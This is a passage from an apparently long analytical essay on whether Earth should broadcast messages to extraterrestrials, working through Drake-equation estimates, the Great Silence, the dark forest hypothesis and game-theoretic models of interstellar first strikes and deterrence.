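*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that published estimates of Drake's N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Converting N to λ requires the number of stars a message would reach. At the top estimate, about one in 3,000 of the galaxy's 300 billion stars has a civilisation. A message that reaches 1,000 stars would have 0.33 listeners on average, and one that covers 300,000 stars in a cluster like M13 would have 100. So even at the highest published estimate, crowding hardly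 affects a message to nearby stars, but it could determine whether Earth should send one to a cluster, like the Arecibo message.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a single best guess for each factor in Drake's equation creates false confidence. They illustrate this with nine made-up factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Taking the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, with a less than one in 10^43 chance of having none. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together, which makes their product tiny.

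They then did the same with the real equation. The largest uncertainty by far is how often life begins, for which they used a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N was 27 million and the median was 0.32. They estimated a 52% chance that N is below 1, which they treat as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

A 52% chance of being alone makes a strike less likely, but it makes a friendly reply less likely in the same proportion, so the break-even ratio doesn't change. The ratio depends instead on how many other civilisations there are if we are not alone.

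The upper end of the distribution for λ matters more to a sender than the median, because even a small chance of many civilisations can dominate the decision. Suppose Earth is 99% sure that λ is 0.01 and gives a 1% chance to λ being 100. There is then about a 1.5% chance that a friend hears and a 0.64% chance that an enemy does. The break-even ratio is 2.3, compared with 49.9 if Earth were certain that λ was 0.01. Most of the possible gain and almost all of the possible harm come from the unlikely case in which λ is 100.

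### What the silence rules out

The Great Silence should lower these estimates, but by how much depends on what astronomers would have noticed. Sandberg and colleagues worked through several possibilities:

| What the silence is taken to show | Chance that N is below 1 | Mean of N |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before any evidence) | 52% | 27 million |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 2.5 million |
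| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 78,000 |
| No civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies | 66% | 19 million |
| No civilisation has ever settled this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 0.07 |

The failure to find radio signals barely changes the chance that humanity is alone, but it sharply lowers the expected number of civilisations because it counts most heavily against a crowded galaxy. That would strengthen the case for METI, since the case for silence is strongest if the galaxy is crowded.

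Drake's N counts civilisations that others can detect, but λ counts those that can hear, including any that only listen and so would not appear in a radio survey. Sandberg and colleagues allow for surveys systematically missing civilisations in this way, and their answer then falls somewhere between the estimate before the evidence and the estimate after it. If every civilisation hides, we can infer almost nothing from the silence about how many are listening.

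This doesn't make hiding a likely explanation. Suppose the galaxy has 10,000 civilisations and each has a 99% chance of staying inconspicuous. About 100 would be conspicuous, and the chance of there being none is e^(−100). Even if each had a 99.99% chance, the chance of there being none would be only 37%. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about self-destruction, which explains little if 1% of civilisations escape it. A believer in the dark forest can reply that someone destroys the conspicuous ones, but then the destruction has to be almost perfectly reliable.

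The lack of radio signals may need no special explanation. Vidal and colleagues reject the argument that finding no probes or traces of visits means humanity must be alone, because hardly anyone has searched for them systematically. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) calculates that two civilisations are unlikely to complete an exchange unless they last more than about 3,000 years. Humanity has used radio for only a century, so it could have heard nothing even if other civilisations in the galaxy were willing to communicate.

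The absence of settlers is harder to explain. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, distinguish quiet civilisations from loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. They start from the idea that intelligent life must get through several very unlikely evolutionary steps. With n such steps, a planet's chance of producing intelligent life is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. For n = 6, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most intelligent life should appear far in the future, and humanity looks strangely early.

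Their explanation is that loud civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that these civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. Nobody on Earth sees them because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so they would arrive soon after their light does. Humanity's descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

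In this model, the decision to broadcast depends mainly on quiet civilisations, because loud ones expand in every direction whether Earth broadcasts or not. If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones and each quiet one lasts a million years, there must be more than ten million quiet ones for every loud one before we should expect even one other to be active in our galaxy now. If the ratio were a thousand to one, the expected number would be below 0.0001, and broadcasting would be almost pointless and almost harmless.

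The premise about unlikely steps is in dispute. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative with no such steps. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the original idea and replies that it leads naturally to the simplest explanation of the silence, which is that intelligence is very rare.

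Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, avoids that dispute with a simpler model, in which some galaxies produce things that spread and make space uninhabitable, such as self-copying probes. The model's only parameters are the rate at which galaxies produce these things, the speed at which they spread, and a starting date. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced them. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

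Either expansion that makes regions uninhabitable is extraordinarily rare, or it has not yet reached humanity's region. Humanity's existence alone can't settle which, because nobody could be alive in a region that had become uninhabitable. Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that if machines spread without harnessing energy on a galactic scale, the lack of a visible frontier is only weak evidence that nobody is expanding.

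This evidence bears mainly on civilisations that spread or transmit. The hostile civilisation in the argument for silence might do neither. It could stay at home, listen, and strike only when it heard someone. It would leave almost no trace, and a broadcast would greatly affect whether it found Earth. A machine that consumes every planet it reaches would be more frightening, but it wouldn't need a message to find Earth.

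### Why a listener is probably older

Even if humanity knew how many civilisations were listening, it would not know their strength, but there is a statistical reason to expect them to be stronger than humanity. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares civilisations to trees in an old forest. Perhaps 1% of the trees that sprout live for a thousand years, but these make up much more than 1% of the trees standing on any given day, because they stand for so long.

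Their model assumes that civilisations' lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean τ. The chance of contact with a civilisation is proportional to its lifetime, and contact can happen at any point in that lifetime. For a fixed τ, these assumptions give a chance of e^(−t/τ) that the contacted civilisation is more than t years old. If the average lifetime is 10,000 years, there is a 99% chance that the other side has had its technology for longer than Earth's century of radio, and a 90% chance that it has had it for at least a thousand years.

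Nobody knows τ, so Kipping and colleagues average over all values up to a maximum. They find that contact is more likely with an older civilisation than a younger one if this maximum exceeds about 2.7 times humanity's present technological age. If that age is counted from the start of radio, the threshold is only about 270 years.

The ages of planets also suggest that other civilisations may have had a head start on ours. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* cites an estimate that Earth-like planets in the galaxy's habitable zone are on average 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth. That head start may be smaller nearby. Vidal and colleagues report one study in which 75% of stars in the galactic habitable zone are older than the Sun, and another in which only 53% of comparable nearby stars are.

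If civilisations often destroy themselves, the surviving ones would be younger, but still older than ours. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) simulated the galaxy with different risks of annihilation. Civilisations were up to 10 billion years old with no risk, but most were younger than 10 million years when the annihilation parameter was 0.1. Even a civilisation one million years old, which is very young in that simulation, would have had its technology ten thousand times longer than humanity has had radio.

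A better objection is that old civilisations may become hard to detect, perhaps because they hide or lose interest in contact. Kipping and colleagues accept that this could reverse their result if detectability fell fast enough with age. But a civilisation that hides can still have excellent receivers, so the objection affects only whom Earth is likely to discover, not who is likely to hear it. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025) argues that the first civilisation humans detect will probably be unusually loud and perhaps close to collapse. Here too, humans would learn little from the discovery about the quiet civilisations that might receive a message.

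Many formal models leave out this difference in strength. The two players are in the same position, and each has reason to fear the other, in Navarro and Pereau's survival game and in the equilibria of *Dark Forest Theory* where both sides strike or both hold back. A civilisation a million years ahead of Earth would have little to fear from it today. This removes one motive for attack, but it also removes the fear of retaliation that might deter one. Earth's response would not be worth modelling, and the outcome would depend mainly on what the listener wants.

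In the Poisson calculation, age raises h. Suppose 5% of listeners are hostile. If only a fifth of them can strike across interstellar space, h is 0.01 and the break-even ratio in a sparse sky is 50. If all of them can, h is 0.05 and the ratio falls to 10. But age also makes friendly civilisations more useful, since, as Baum and colleagues point out, a civilisation strong enough to destroy humanity might also be able to solve many of its problems. If help from an older civilisation were worth five times as much, it would offset the increase in h.

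### The comparison with colonial history

Hawking and others expect humanity to fare as badly against a stronger civilisation as weaker societies did under colonisation. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that advanced societies are kind. But technological superiority was only one cause of the damage. In the Americas, Europeans arrived in person, wanted land and labour, and brought diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. A radio reply involves none of these. The comparison therefore fits a civilisation that can cross interstellar space and wants something here, the case Borisenko considers unlikely.

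The gap in technology would also be much larger. Colonisers and colonised belonged to one species, and at most a few thousand years of technical development separated them. Kipping and colleagues expect a gap that could run to millions or billions of years, and they doubt that human behaviour is any guide to an intelligence that old. All the historical cases come from a single species, so they show that h could be well above zero but not what its value is.

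Some writers expect the opposite, that stronger civilisations will tend to be more peaceful because aggressive ones ruin themselves. Baum and colleagues describe one version, in which rapid expansion exhausts resources and ends in ecological collapse, so only slow expanders last. If peaceful and aggressive civilisations arise equally often but the peaceful ones last ten times as long, then ten out of every eleven that exist at any moment are peaceful.

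The argument's weak point is its assumption that aggression shortens a civilisation's life. A society could manage its own planet carefully, keep peace among its members and still destroy strangers. If removing rivals made such a society last ten times longer, the same arithmetic would make ten out of eleven civilisations aggressive. Hanson and colleagues note that competing species and cultures on Earth have tended to expand whenever they could, and that a few expanding civilisations could affect the universe more than all the others combined. Longevity probably selects for some traits, but nobody has shown that kindness to outsiders is one of them.

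Indifference may be the more plausible result of a very large gap. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* calls it "preposterous" to contemplate communication with civilisations a billion years older than ours. If most listeners don't care about Earth, both f and h are small, which would remove most of the danger of a crowded galaxy. For example, if each fell to a hundredth of its value in the table above, 100 listeners would be equivalent to one listener at the original values, and the break-even ratio would rise from 1.6 to 39.5.

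It would do so only if it reduced the number of enemies as much as the number of friends. A friend has to care enough about Earth to answer, but an enemy might have automated its defences long ago and since lost interest in its neighbours. If f alone fell to a hundredth of its value, there would be two enemies for every friend. With 100 listeners, the break-even ratio would then be about 0.6, so Earth should broadcast only if destruction would be less bad than a friendly reply would be good.

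## Why a civilisation that is found might be attacked

The calculations so far have taken the share of hostile listeners as an input. An attack across interstellar space would take so much time and so many resources that nobody would launch one without a motive. A listener might want what another civilisation has, expect that civilisation to strike first, or worry that a weak civilisation will become a threat.

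### From deadly probes to the dark forest

Long before anyone spoke of a dark forest, science fiction writers had imagined predators that keep the galaxy quiet. Fred Saberhagen's stories of the 1960s feature berserkers, self-copying machines that set out to destroy all life. Brin's 1983 review of explanations for the Great Silence included a similar possibility, "deadly probes". Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) compares humanity to an infant lost in the woods, whose crying attracts wolves.

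Those predators are hostile from the start, but in *The Dark Forest* (2008), Liu Cixin argued that civilisations with no wish to harm anyone would end up behaving the same way. In the prologue, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives the sociologist Luo Ji the two axioms about survival and finite matter, mentions two further concepts and leaves him to work out the rest.

One concept is the chain of suspicion. Even if two civilisations are benevolent, neither can be sure that the other is. Each is also unsure whether the other believes it to be benevolent, and so on without end. The other concept is the technological explosion. A primitive civilisation might advance greatly in less time than a message takes to travel between stars, so its present weakness does not guarantee that others are safe from it. Luo Ji concludes that every civilisation is an armed hunter in a dark forest, who keeps quiet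 and shoots anyone he finds. Such a hunter would leave almost no trace, which makes the dark forest easier to reconcile with the Great Silence than the berserkers are, but also harder to test.

According to *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* (2023), critics in China have pointed to social Darwinist tendencies in Liu's trilogy. His cosmos also resembles the world of neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states with no government above them must provide for their own security, and this may be part of why readers find the hypothesis plausible. *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, calls the idea engaging fantasy and objects that "the game theory doesn't make sense". This is too harsh, because the game theory works under some conditions, though narrower ones than the novel suggests.

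### Fighting over matter

Liu's second axiom suggests that civilisations will fight over resources. Borisenko objected that two civilisations around different stars have no resources that both can easily reach. A second objection is that taking a neighbour's resources would not delay a growing civilisation's shortage for long. A civilisation that grows by 1% a year doubles in size every 70 years, so if it destroys a neighbour and takes a stock of matter equal to its own, it puts off its shortage by 70 years. A projectile travelling at half the speed of light would need 100 years to reach a target 50 light years away, which is longer than the delay gained.

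Competition for matter is a poor reason to attack a civilisation for broadcasting. A civilisation that has lasted a million years must have grown far more slowly than 1% a year for most of that time, so it has learned to live without much growth. One that keeps expanding from star to star would reach Earth whether or not Earth sent a message.

The formal version of the argument doesn't need this motive. *Dark Forest Theory* lists finite resources among its axioms but never uses that axiom in its model. Scarcity matters only informally, because it might make civilisations more afraid of one another and so more likely to attack.

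### The Hobbesian trap

In a Hobbesian trap, two parties attack each other, even though both would prefer peace, because each fears that the other will strike first. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common authority have reason to attack one another out of fear. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed the same problem between nuclear powers as "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

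Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, apply the trap to first contact. They begin with a game between the United States and the Soviet Union, then extend the reasoning to two civilisations that have found each other. For example, suppose civilisations A and B know each other's location and each has weapons that can reach the other. The table shows invented payoffs for A, and B's are the mirror image.

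| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 10 | −100 |
| A strikes | 8 | −20 |

Neither side wants a war, since the payoff is 8 for striking a peaceful neighbour and 10 for leaving it alone. But if B is going to strike, A does much better by striking too, because A then destroys some of B's weapons and suffers less damage. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides refrain and one in which both strike.

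Let r be the chance that B strikes. Refraining is then worth 10(1 − r) − 100r, or 10 − 110r, to A, and striking is worth 8(1 − r) − 20r, or 8 − 28r. Refraining is better only if r is below 2/82, or about 2.4%, so A should attack even if it is 97% sure that B will refrain. If B reasons in the same way, both strike and get −20, when they could have had 10 by refraining.

Game theorists call the war equilibrium risk-dominant, meaning that it is the safer choice when a player is unsure what the other will do. The usual test assumes that the other side is equally likely to strike or refrain, which makes refraining worth −45 on average and striking −6. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that fear could push both sides into the risk-dominant strategy and that contact is an underestimated threat to humanity's existence. They also consider it dangerous to spread information about another civilisation's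 location. However, Dam quotes their remark that the conclusion that we ought to strike first "might be premature".

The 2.4% depends heavily on the payoffs. An unnecessary strike lowers A's payoff by only 2 points in this example, but using an interstellar weapon might lower it much more. If every strike lowered A's payoff by another 28 points, A would refrain as long as r was below 30/82, or 37%. If plunder instead raised the payoff from striking a peaceful neighbour to 12, striking would be the dominant strategy whether or not A feared its neighbour.

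The −20 is harder to justify between stars than on Earth. A nuclear first strike can protect the attacker by destroying missiles still in their silos. A weapon sent to a star 50 light years away takes at least 50 years to arrive, and it can't stop anything the other side has launched in the meantime. If the two sides' weapons pass each other on the way, both sides may suffer the full −100. Striking is then worth 8 − 108r and refraining is worth 10 − 110r, so refraining is better unless an attack is certain.

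The trap returns, though, if striking gives A even a little protection. If striking reduces the loss from 100 to 90, A should refrain only when r is below 17%. The decision therefore depends heavily on timing, because a pre-emptive strike is useful against a neighbour that will attack in a thousand years but not against one that has already fired.

In the later paper *Saved by the Dark Forest*, however, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many others we haven't seen, and that something prevents them from attacking.

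### How far suspicion spreads

A peaceful civilisation might strike because it fears that its neighbour is afraid of it. This chain of suspicion is supposed to make the trap inescapable even if few civilisations are hostile, but with the payoffs in the table, it leads to a strike only if there is enough hostility to begin with.

Suppose 1% of civilisations strike whatever they find and the rest have the payoffs above. A peaceful civilisation puts the risk of being attacked at 1%, below its limit of 2.4%, so it doesn't strike. It knows that other peaceful civilisations also refrain for the same reason, so its estimate stays at 1%. But if 3% always strike, the risk exceeds every peaceful civilisation's limit, so they all strike too and the chance of attack jumps to 100%.

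*Dark Forest Theory* proves a general version of this. Let π be the share that always strikes, and F(r) the share of peaceful civilisations that would strike if they thought the risk of attack was r. Each further step of suspicion then changes the estimated risk from r to

π + (1 − π) × F(r)

The chain stops wherever this formula's output equals its input. Fear can grow from any starting point to certainty only if peaceful civilisations differ in the risk they tolerate and some are willing to strike when the risk is almost zero. If their limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, F(r) equals r. A risk of 1% then grows to about 10% after ten steps and 64% after a hundred, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Liu's axioms don't imply such a spread. Until its revision in September 2026, the derivation included the claim that any threat above zero would grow to certainty.

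Schaefer and Sohn find a similar process in a model of Hobbes's original argument about people. Their agents care how their possessions compare with other agents', and uncertainty about one another's preferences gradually destroys trust until they are in a state of war. Suspicion can spread in this way, but how far it spreads between civilisations depends on how many are nervous as well as how many are hostile, and nobody can estimate either number.

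### Whether reassurance is possible

Neighbours on Earth could try to escape the trap by talking, but Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that civilisations at different stars cannot, because signals alone can't teach either side the other's language. They rely on the view that words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a context. Someone who lands among strangers can learn their language by watching what they do as they speak, but someone who receives a radio message can't watch the senders. Asking what a word means and getting a reply would take a century if the other civilisation were 50 light years away.

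Kuusela and Roy (2024) suggest in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* that a very simple message, such as "I am not a threat", might be understood. But a hostile civilisation could send the same message, so even if the two sides understood each other perfectly, neither would know whether to believe the other.

Actions can be more convincing than words if a hostile civilisation would lose more by them than a peaceful one. Suppose a neighbour's trust is worth 10 points to a civilisation. A peaceful civilisation loses 4 points by destroying its own interstellar weapons, and a would-be conqueror loses 15. Only the peaceful one will disarm, so disarmament is good evidence of peaceful intentions and needs no translation. If the conqueror lost only 8, both would disarm and the neighbour would learn nothing. In *Dark Forest Theory*'s version of this game,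 once all peaceful civilisations send such a signal, failing to send it is proof of hostility, so a peaceful civilisation that kept to itself would be taken for a hostile one.

Earth would struggle to use this method. It has no interstellar weapons to give up, and an observer 50 light years away could hardly check whether it had secretly kept some. A broadcast might itself count as a costly signal, since it exposes the sender to danger, but a listener could also take it as a sign that the sender is dangerous. In the last novel of Liu's trilogy, an alien called Singer thinks that civilisations that do not fear the dark forest will expand and attack without fear, and so treats a careless broadcast as a reason to shoot.

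### When to strike first

Two self-published models from 2026 give exact conditions for a first strike. According to Dam, a civilisation in Kwan Hong Tan's model that has received a signal attacks if μ is at least C/D. Presumably μ is the chance that the sender is dangerous, C the cost of a strike and D the damage it would prevent. If the damage is a thousand times the cost, a 0.1% chance of danger is enough. Tan also concludes that a dark forest requires an effective first strike, and in a separate simulation treats it as arising only under certain conditions.

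Changkun Ou's model, in *Dark Forest Theory*, leads to a less alarming rule. Let q be the chance that a strike succeeds, M the loss from extinction and K the cost of a strike. A civilisation that waits has a chance r that its neighbour attacks and a chance q that the attack succeeds, so its expected loss is r × q × M. A civilisation that strikes pays K and fails with probability 1 − q. Failure reveals its position, and the neighbour's return strike also succeeds with probability q. Its expected loss is (1 − q) × q × M + K. Striking is therefore better if

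r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

If strikes take few resources and succeed nine times in ten, a civilisation should attack when it puts the risk of being attacked above about 10%. If strikes succeed half the time, it should wait until the risk is above 50%. When a civilisation has no idea whether a peaceful neighbour would strike or wait, striking is the safer choice if q, the chance that a strike succeeds, is above (1 − π)/2, where π is the share of civilisations that are always hostile. If that share is 10%, striking is safer when the success rate is above 45%.

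Under Tan's rule, even the smallest suspicion justifies an attack if D is large enough. Ou's rule always requires a risk of at least 1 − q, however terrible extinction would be, because a failed attack may also lead to extinction. Ou's rule is better for two civilisations that can destroy each other, although it leaves out weapons the target has already launched.

Neither model provides a good reason to attack humanity as it is today, because Earth cannot yet launch a strike for an attacker to pre-empt. An attacker would have to fear that Earth might become a threat later.

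### The fear of a growing neighbour

Theorists of war have a similar explanation for why a strong state might attack a weaker one. If the weaker state is growing fast and cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is strong, the stronger state may prefer to fight while it can still win. After the Second World War, many people in the United States argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. The United States didn't attack, so this motive doesn't always lead to war.

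Kuusela and Roy simulated this situation with two civilisations. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises along an S-shaped curve, and a higher level lets it observe and attack over a greater distance. At each step, one civilisation chosen at random can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys the target if the target is weaker and within reach. A civilisation loses 1 point if an attack destroys it. The penalty for attacking, which mainly represents moral reluctance, is 0 for "selfish" civilisations and 0.1 for "weakly universalist" ones, which put some value on the lives of others.

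Kuusela and Roy found that attacks were rare when they reduced the attacker's payoff and common when they had no effect on it. When attacking brought even a small reward, about half of all actions were attacks. They then tested what happens when a strong civilisation expects a weak one to overtake it, and varied what the strong civilisation assumes about the weak one. At level 1 it assumes that the weak civilisation acts at random, and at level 2 that it plans rationally.

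| Strong civilisation | What it does when a weaker one may overtake it |
|---|---|
| Selfish, level 1 or 2 | always attacks |
| Weakly universalist, level 1 | attacks more often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
| Weakly universalist, level 2, knows the other is too | never attacks |
| Weakly universalist, level 2, thinks the other may be selfish (50%) | attacks in up to about 23% of runs |

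In the third case, more careful reasoning prevents war, because the strong civilisation sees that its neighbour, once ahead, would have no reason to spend resources attacking a rival that could no longer threaten it. Doubt about the neighbour's motives brings the danger back and also makes the weak civilisation hide more often. It hides in 8% of runs or fewer when it knows that the other is weakly universalist, and in roughly 30% to 50% when it is unsure.

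These results only weakly support the idea that decent civilisations might attack out of fear. The 23% figure has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points, so the true rate in that setting could be close to zero. The finding that selfish civilisations always fight follows largely from the assumption that attacking carries no penalty. The two civilisations also always know each other's location, so "hiding" disguises only how advanced a civilisation is, whereas radio silence is meant to conceal its existence. The simulation can therefore show what might happen after discovery, but not how much silence would help.

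Attacks also take effect immediately in the model, which may be its most important simplification. In the earlier example of a broadcast sent in 2030, the projectile arrives in 2180, which gives Earth 150 years to develop. If Earth's strength doubled every 20 years, it would be about 180 times stronger by then. A civilisation that was 100 times stronger than Earth was in 2030, and had not advanced since, would be attacking a stronger opponent.

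The technological explosion is therefore also a reason not to attack. A civilisation a million years ahead could ignore this risk, but it would also have little reason to expect Earth to catch up. The motive to attack is strongest for a civilisation that is far enough ahead to strike safely but that Earth could still catch up with.

How often such leads disappear depends on how irregular technological growth is. *Dark Forest Theory* gives an upper limit for the chance that a weak civilisation unexpectedly becomes a deadly threat during one exchange of signals. The limit is σ²/d², where σ measures how unpredictable growth is and d is the gap between the level at which the civilisation would be dangerous and the level it would reach through steady growth. Both are measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the gap is a factor of 1,000 (d ≈ 6.9) and forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of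 about three (σ = 1). The chance is then at most 2.1%, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, it is only two or three in a trillion. The fear of a technological explosion is therefore reasonable only if enormous leaps are much more common than a normal distribution would predict.

Ou also ran a simulation that includes growth, occasional fivefold leaps in capability and weapons limited to the speed of light. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68% of the neighbours they found that were at least five times weaker than themselves, 1% of those of similar strength and none that were stronger. Removing every hostile civilisation barely changed the overall share of discoveries that led non-hostile civilisations to attack, which was 36% with hostile civilisations present and 37% without them.

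This result is closer to Luo Ji's forest than anything in Kuusela and Roy's results, and it is bad news for a newcomer like humanity. But it depends on attackers losing little by striking, which in those runs was 0.05% of what they would lose from extinction. The share fell to 1% when Ou raised that figure to 5%, and to 14% when strikes often revealed the attacker to others. When civilisations had fixed and equal strength, none struck first, although almost all still kept quiet.

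### One target and many hunters

In the cases so far, each potential attacker decides alone. Navarro and Pereau study what happens when many civilisations discover the same planet. Their "world-killer game" is a version of the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does an unpleasant job, but each would prefer someone else to do it. Here the job is destroying the planet, so an attack may be less certain than the number of potential attackers suggests.

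Suppose N hunters have found a planet. Each gains v if anyone destroys it, and a hunter that strikes pays a cost c, which is less than v. They choose at the same time and cannot coordinate. If each strikes with probability p, a hunter that strikes gets v − c. A hunter that waits gets v unless all N − 1 others also wait, so its expected payoff is

v × (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1))

In equilibrium a hunter must be indifferent between striking and waiting, since otherwise it would always do one or the other. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

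(1 − p)^(N−1) = c/v

The chance that no hunter strikes is (1 − p)^N = (c/v)^(N/(N−1)). As N grows, the exponent approaches 1, so the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v. The table uses c/v = 1/5.

| Hunters | Chance that a given hunter strikes | Chance that the planet suffers a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 10 | 16% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 80% |
| no limit | almost 0% | 80% |

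Dam quotes Navarro and Pereau's claim that "a world-killer will always emerge". The formula supports a weaker claim, because 1 − c/v is less than 1 whenever a strike has a cost. The planet becomes slightly safer as hunters join, since each relies more on the others. In other equilibria, one particular hunter always strikes and the rest never do, but hunters that can't communicate have no way to agree on which one.

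This qualifies the earlier finding that more civilisations mean more danger. A message that reaches more civilisations is more likely to reach at least one hunter, but once it has, additional hunters of the same kind do not increase the danger in this game.

The limit of 1 − c/v is alarming mainly because the game assumes that every player wants the planet destroyed and would do it alone if necessary. If the cost of a strike, c, were 90% of its value, v, the limit would be 10%. If the cost exceeded the value, nobody would strike, however many civilisations were watching. The game also treats attacks as anonymous, so c doesn't include the risk of punishment by a witness.

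## Why an attacker might hold back

A civilisation that has found one neighbour doesn't know how many others it has missed, and any of them might see it attack. The victim might also survive and retaliate. An attacker is about as ignorant of its surroundings as humanity is when deciding whether to broadcast, and several writers argue that this uncertainty should make it cautious.

### Four conditions for escaping punishment

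Janne Korhonen took the logic of nuclear deterrence to the stars in *MAD with Aliens?*, whose title refers to mutual assured destruction. He considers a civilisation that attacks a neighbour because the neighbour might one day become a threat. To get away with it, the attacker must identify every target that matters, hit them all hard enough, and destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good. There must also be no other civilisation that is able and willing to attack it in response. The chance of punishment is then

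1 − (P_identified × P_hit × P_destroyed × P_no avenger)

If the attacker is 95% sure of each of the four conditions, the chance of punishment is still 18.5%. At 90% it is 34%. To bring it down to 1%, the attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

Distance makes such confidence hard to reach. Korhonen calculates that even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would need at least another 200 years to arrive. By then the target might have built habitats far from its home planet or sent ships to other stars.

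A few survivors could eventually become dangerous. A population of five thousand growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would require 2% growth.) The survivors would not need very advanced weapons either. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about sixty times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

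The 18.5% figure comes from multiplying the four probabilities, which is correct only if the conditions are independent or each probability already takes the others into account, and neither is obviously true. A civilisation with superb telescopes probably has superb weapons too, so the attackers that find every target may be the same ones that destroy every target. If the attacker is 95% sure of each condition separately, the chance that at least one fails ranges from 5%, if all four always fail together, to 20%, if no two ever do. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range. If the three conditions that depend on the attacker's skill always hold or fail together, and the presence of an avenger is independent of them, the chance is about 10%.

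The formula also counts every failed attack as one that gets punished. Survivors may never be able to retaliate, and Korhonen admits that they may not want to, since an attempt would draw attention to them again. So 18.5% is closer to the chance that someone could punish the attacker than to the chance that someone will.

Drawing on the Cold War, Korhonen concludes that an expected loss of between 1% and 10% of everything a civilisation has might be enough to deter it from attacking. One study he cites treats the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia, and the ten largest American cities hold only about 8% of the population. A risk of 18.5%, or even 10%, of losing everything would meet that standard.

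Whether the risk of punishment deters an attacker also depends on what it fears will happen if it waits. A civilisation that sees a 1% chance of attack from its neighbour has little reason to strike first if doing so carries a 10% risk of punishment, but one that sees a 50% chance might well strike. Deterrence should therefore work best when the target poses no danger yet, which is the kind of attack humanity has most reason to worry about today.

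### Whether a witness would act

A civilisation that sees an attack on strangers has lost nothing itself. Korhonen argues that it would still have reason to respond, to protect itself, because a civilisation that destroys one neighbour without provocation may destroy another. But the witness would then be launching a first strike of its own, with the same risk of failure, survivors and further witnesses. Korhonen replies that attacking a civilisation that has shown its willingness to kill and some of its capabilities is different. The witness does know more than the original attacker did, but it could also conclude that the safest response to a dangerous aggressor is to avoid attracting its attention.

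If there are many witnesses, each may leave the punishment to another. This is the volunteer's dilemma from the world-killer game, except that the target is now the aggressor. If the burden of punishing is a fifth of the benefit each witness would get from the aggressor's removal, the chance that at least one of many witnesses acts is about 80%. If the burden exceeds the benefit, nobody acts. The burden might easily exceed the benefit for a witness a thousand light years away, since it would have little to fear from the aggressor for a very long time.

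Korhonen thinks the most likely avengers are relatives, such as colonies of the victim's species, which would probably be in contact with the victim and have an obvious reason to care. Earth has no colonies at other stars to avenge it. Colonies of the attacker's own species might also turn on it, because a civilisation willing to exterminate aliens might not spare competitors that need the same kind of planet.

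The threat of witnesses should most deter anyone who believes in the dark forest. Dam (2026), in *A Dark Forest First Attack Is Rational Only If…*, points out that such a person already thinks hidden hunters are everywhere. On that view, the chance that no dangerous civilisation is watching is zero and Korhonen's formula makes punishment certain, so the belief that is supposed to justify an attack is also a reason not to attack.

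Dam works this into a condition for striking while a dangerous witness looks on. Let H be everything the attacker could lose, π the chance that the witness can bring about its destruction, and q the amount by which seeing the strike raises the chance that it does so. Let h be the chance that the target attacks first if the attacker waits. Striking now makes sense only if waiting would raise the cost of removing the target later by at least

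(π × q − h) × H

Suppose H is 1,000, π is 0.5, q is 0.2 and h is 0.01. Waiting would have to add 90 to the loss, or 9% of everything the attacker has. An unarmed witness still counts in this calculation if it can tell someone who has weapons.

The condition restrains a calm attacker much more than a frightened one. If h rises to 0.15, the expression becomes negative and the witness no longer deters a strike. Dam's stronger claim, that a first attack must also be the attacker's last, holds only when the witness is almost sure to destroy the attacker.

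### Hiding without shooting

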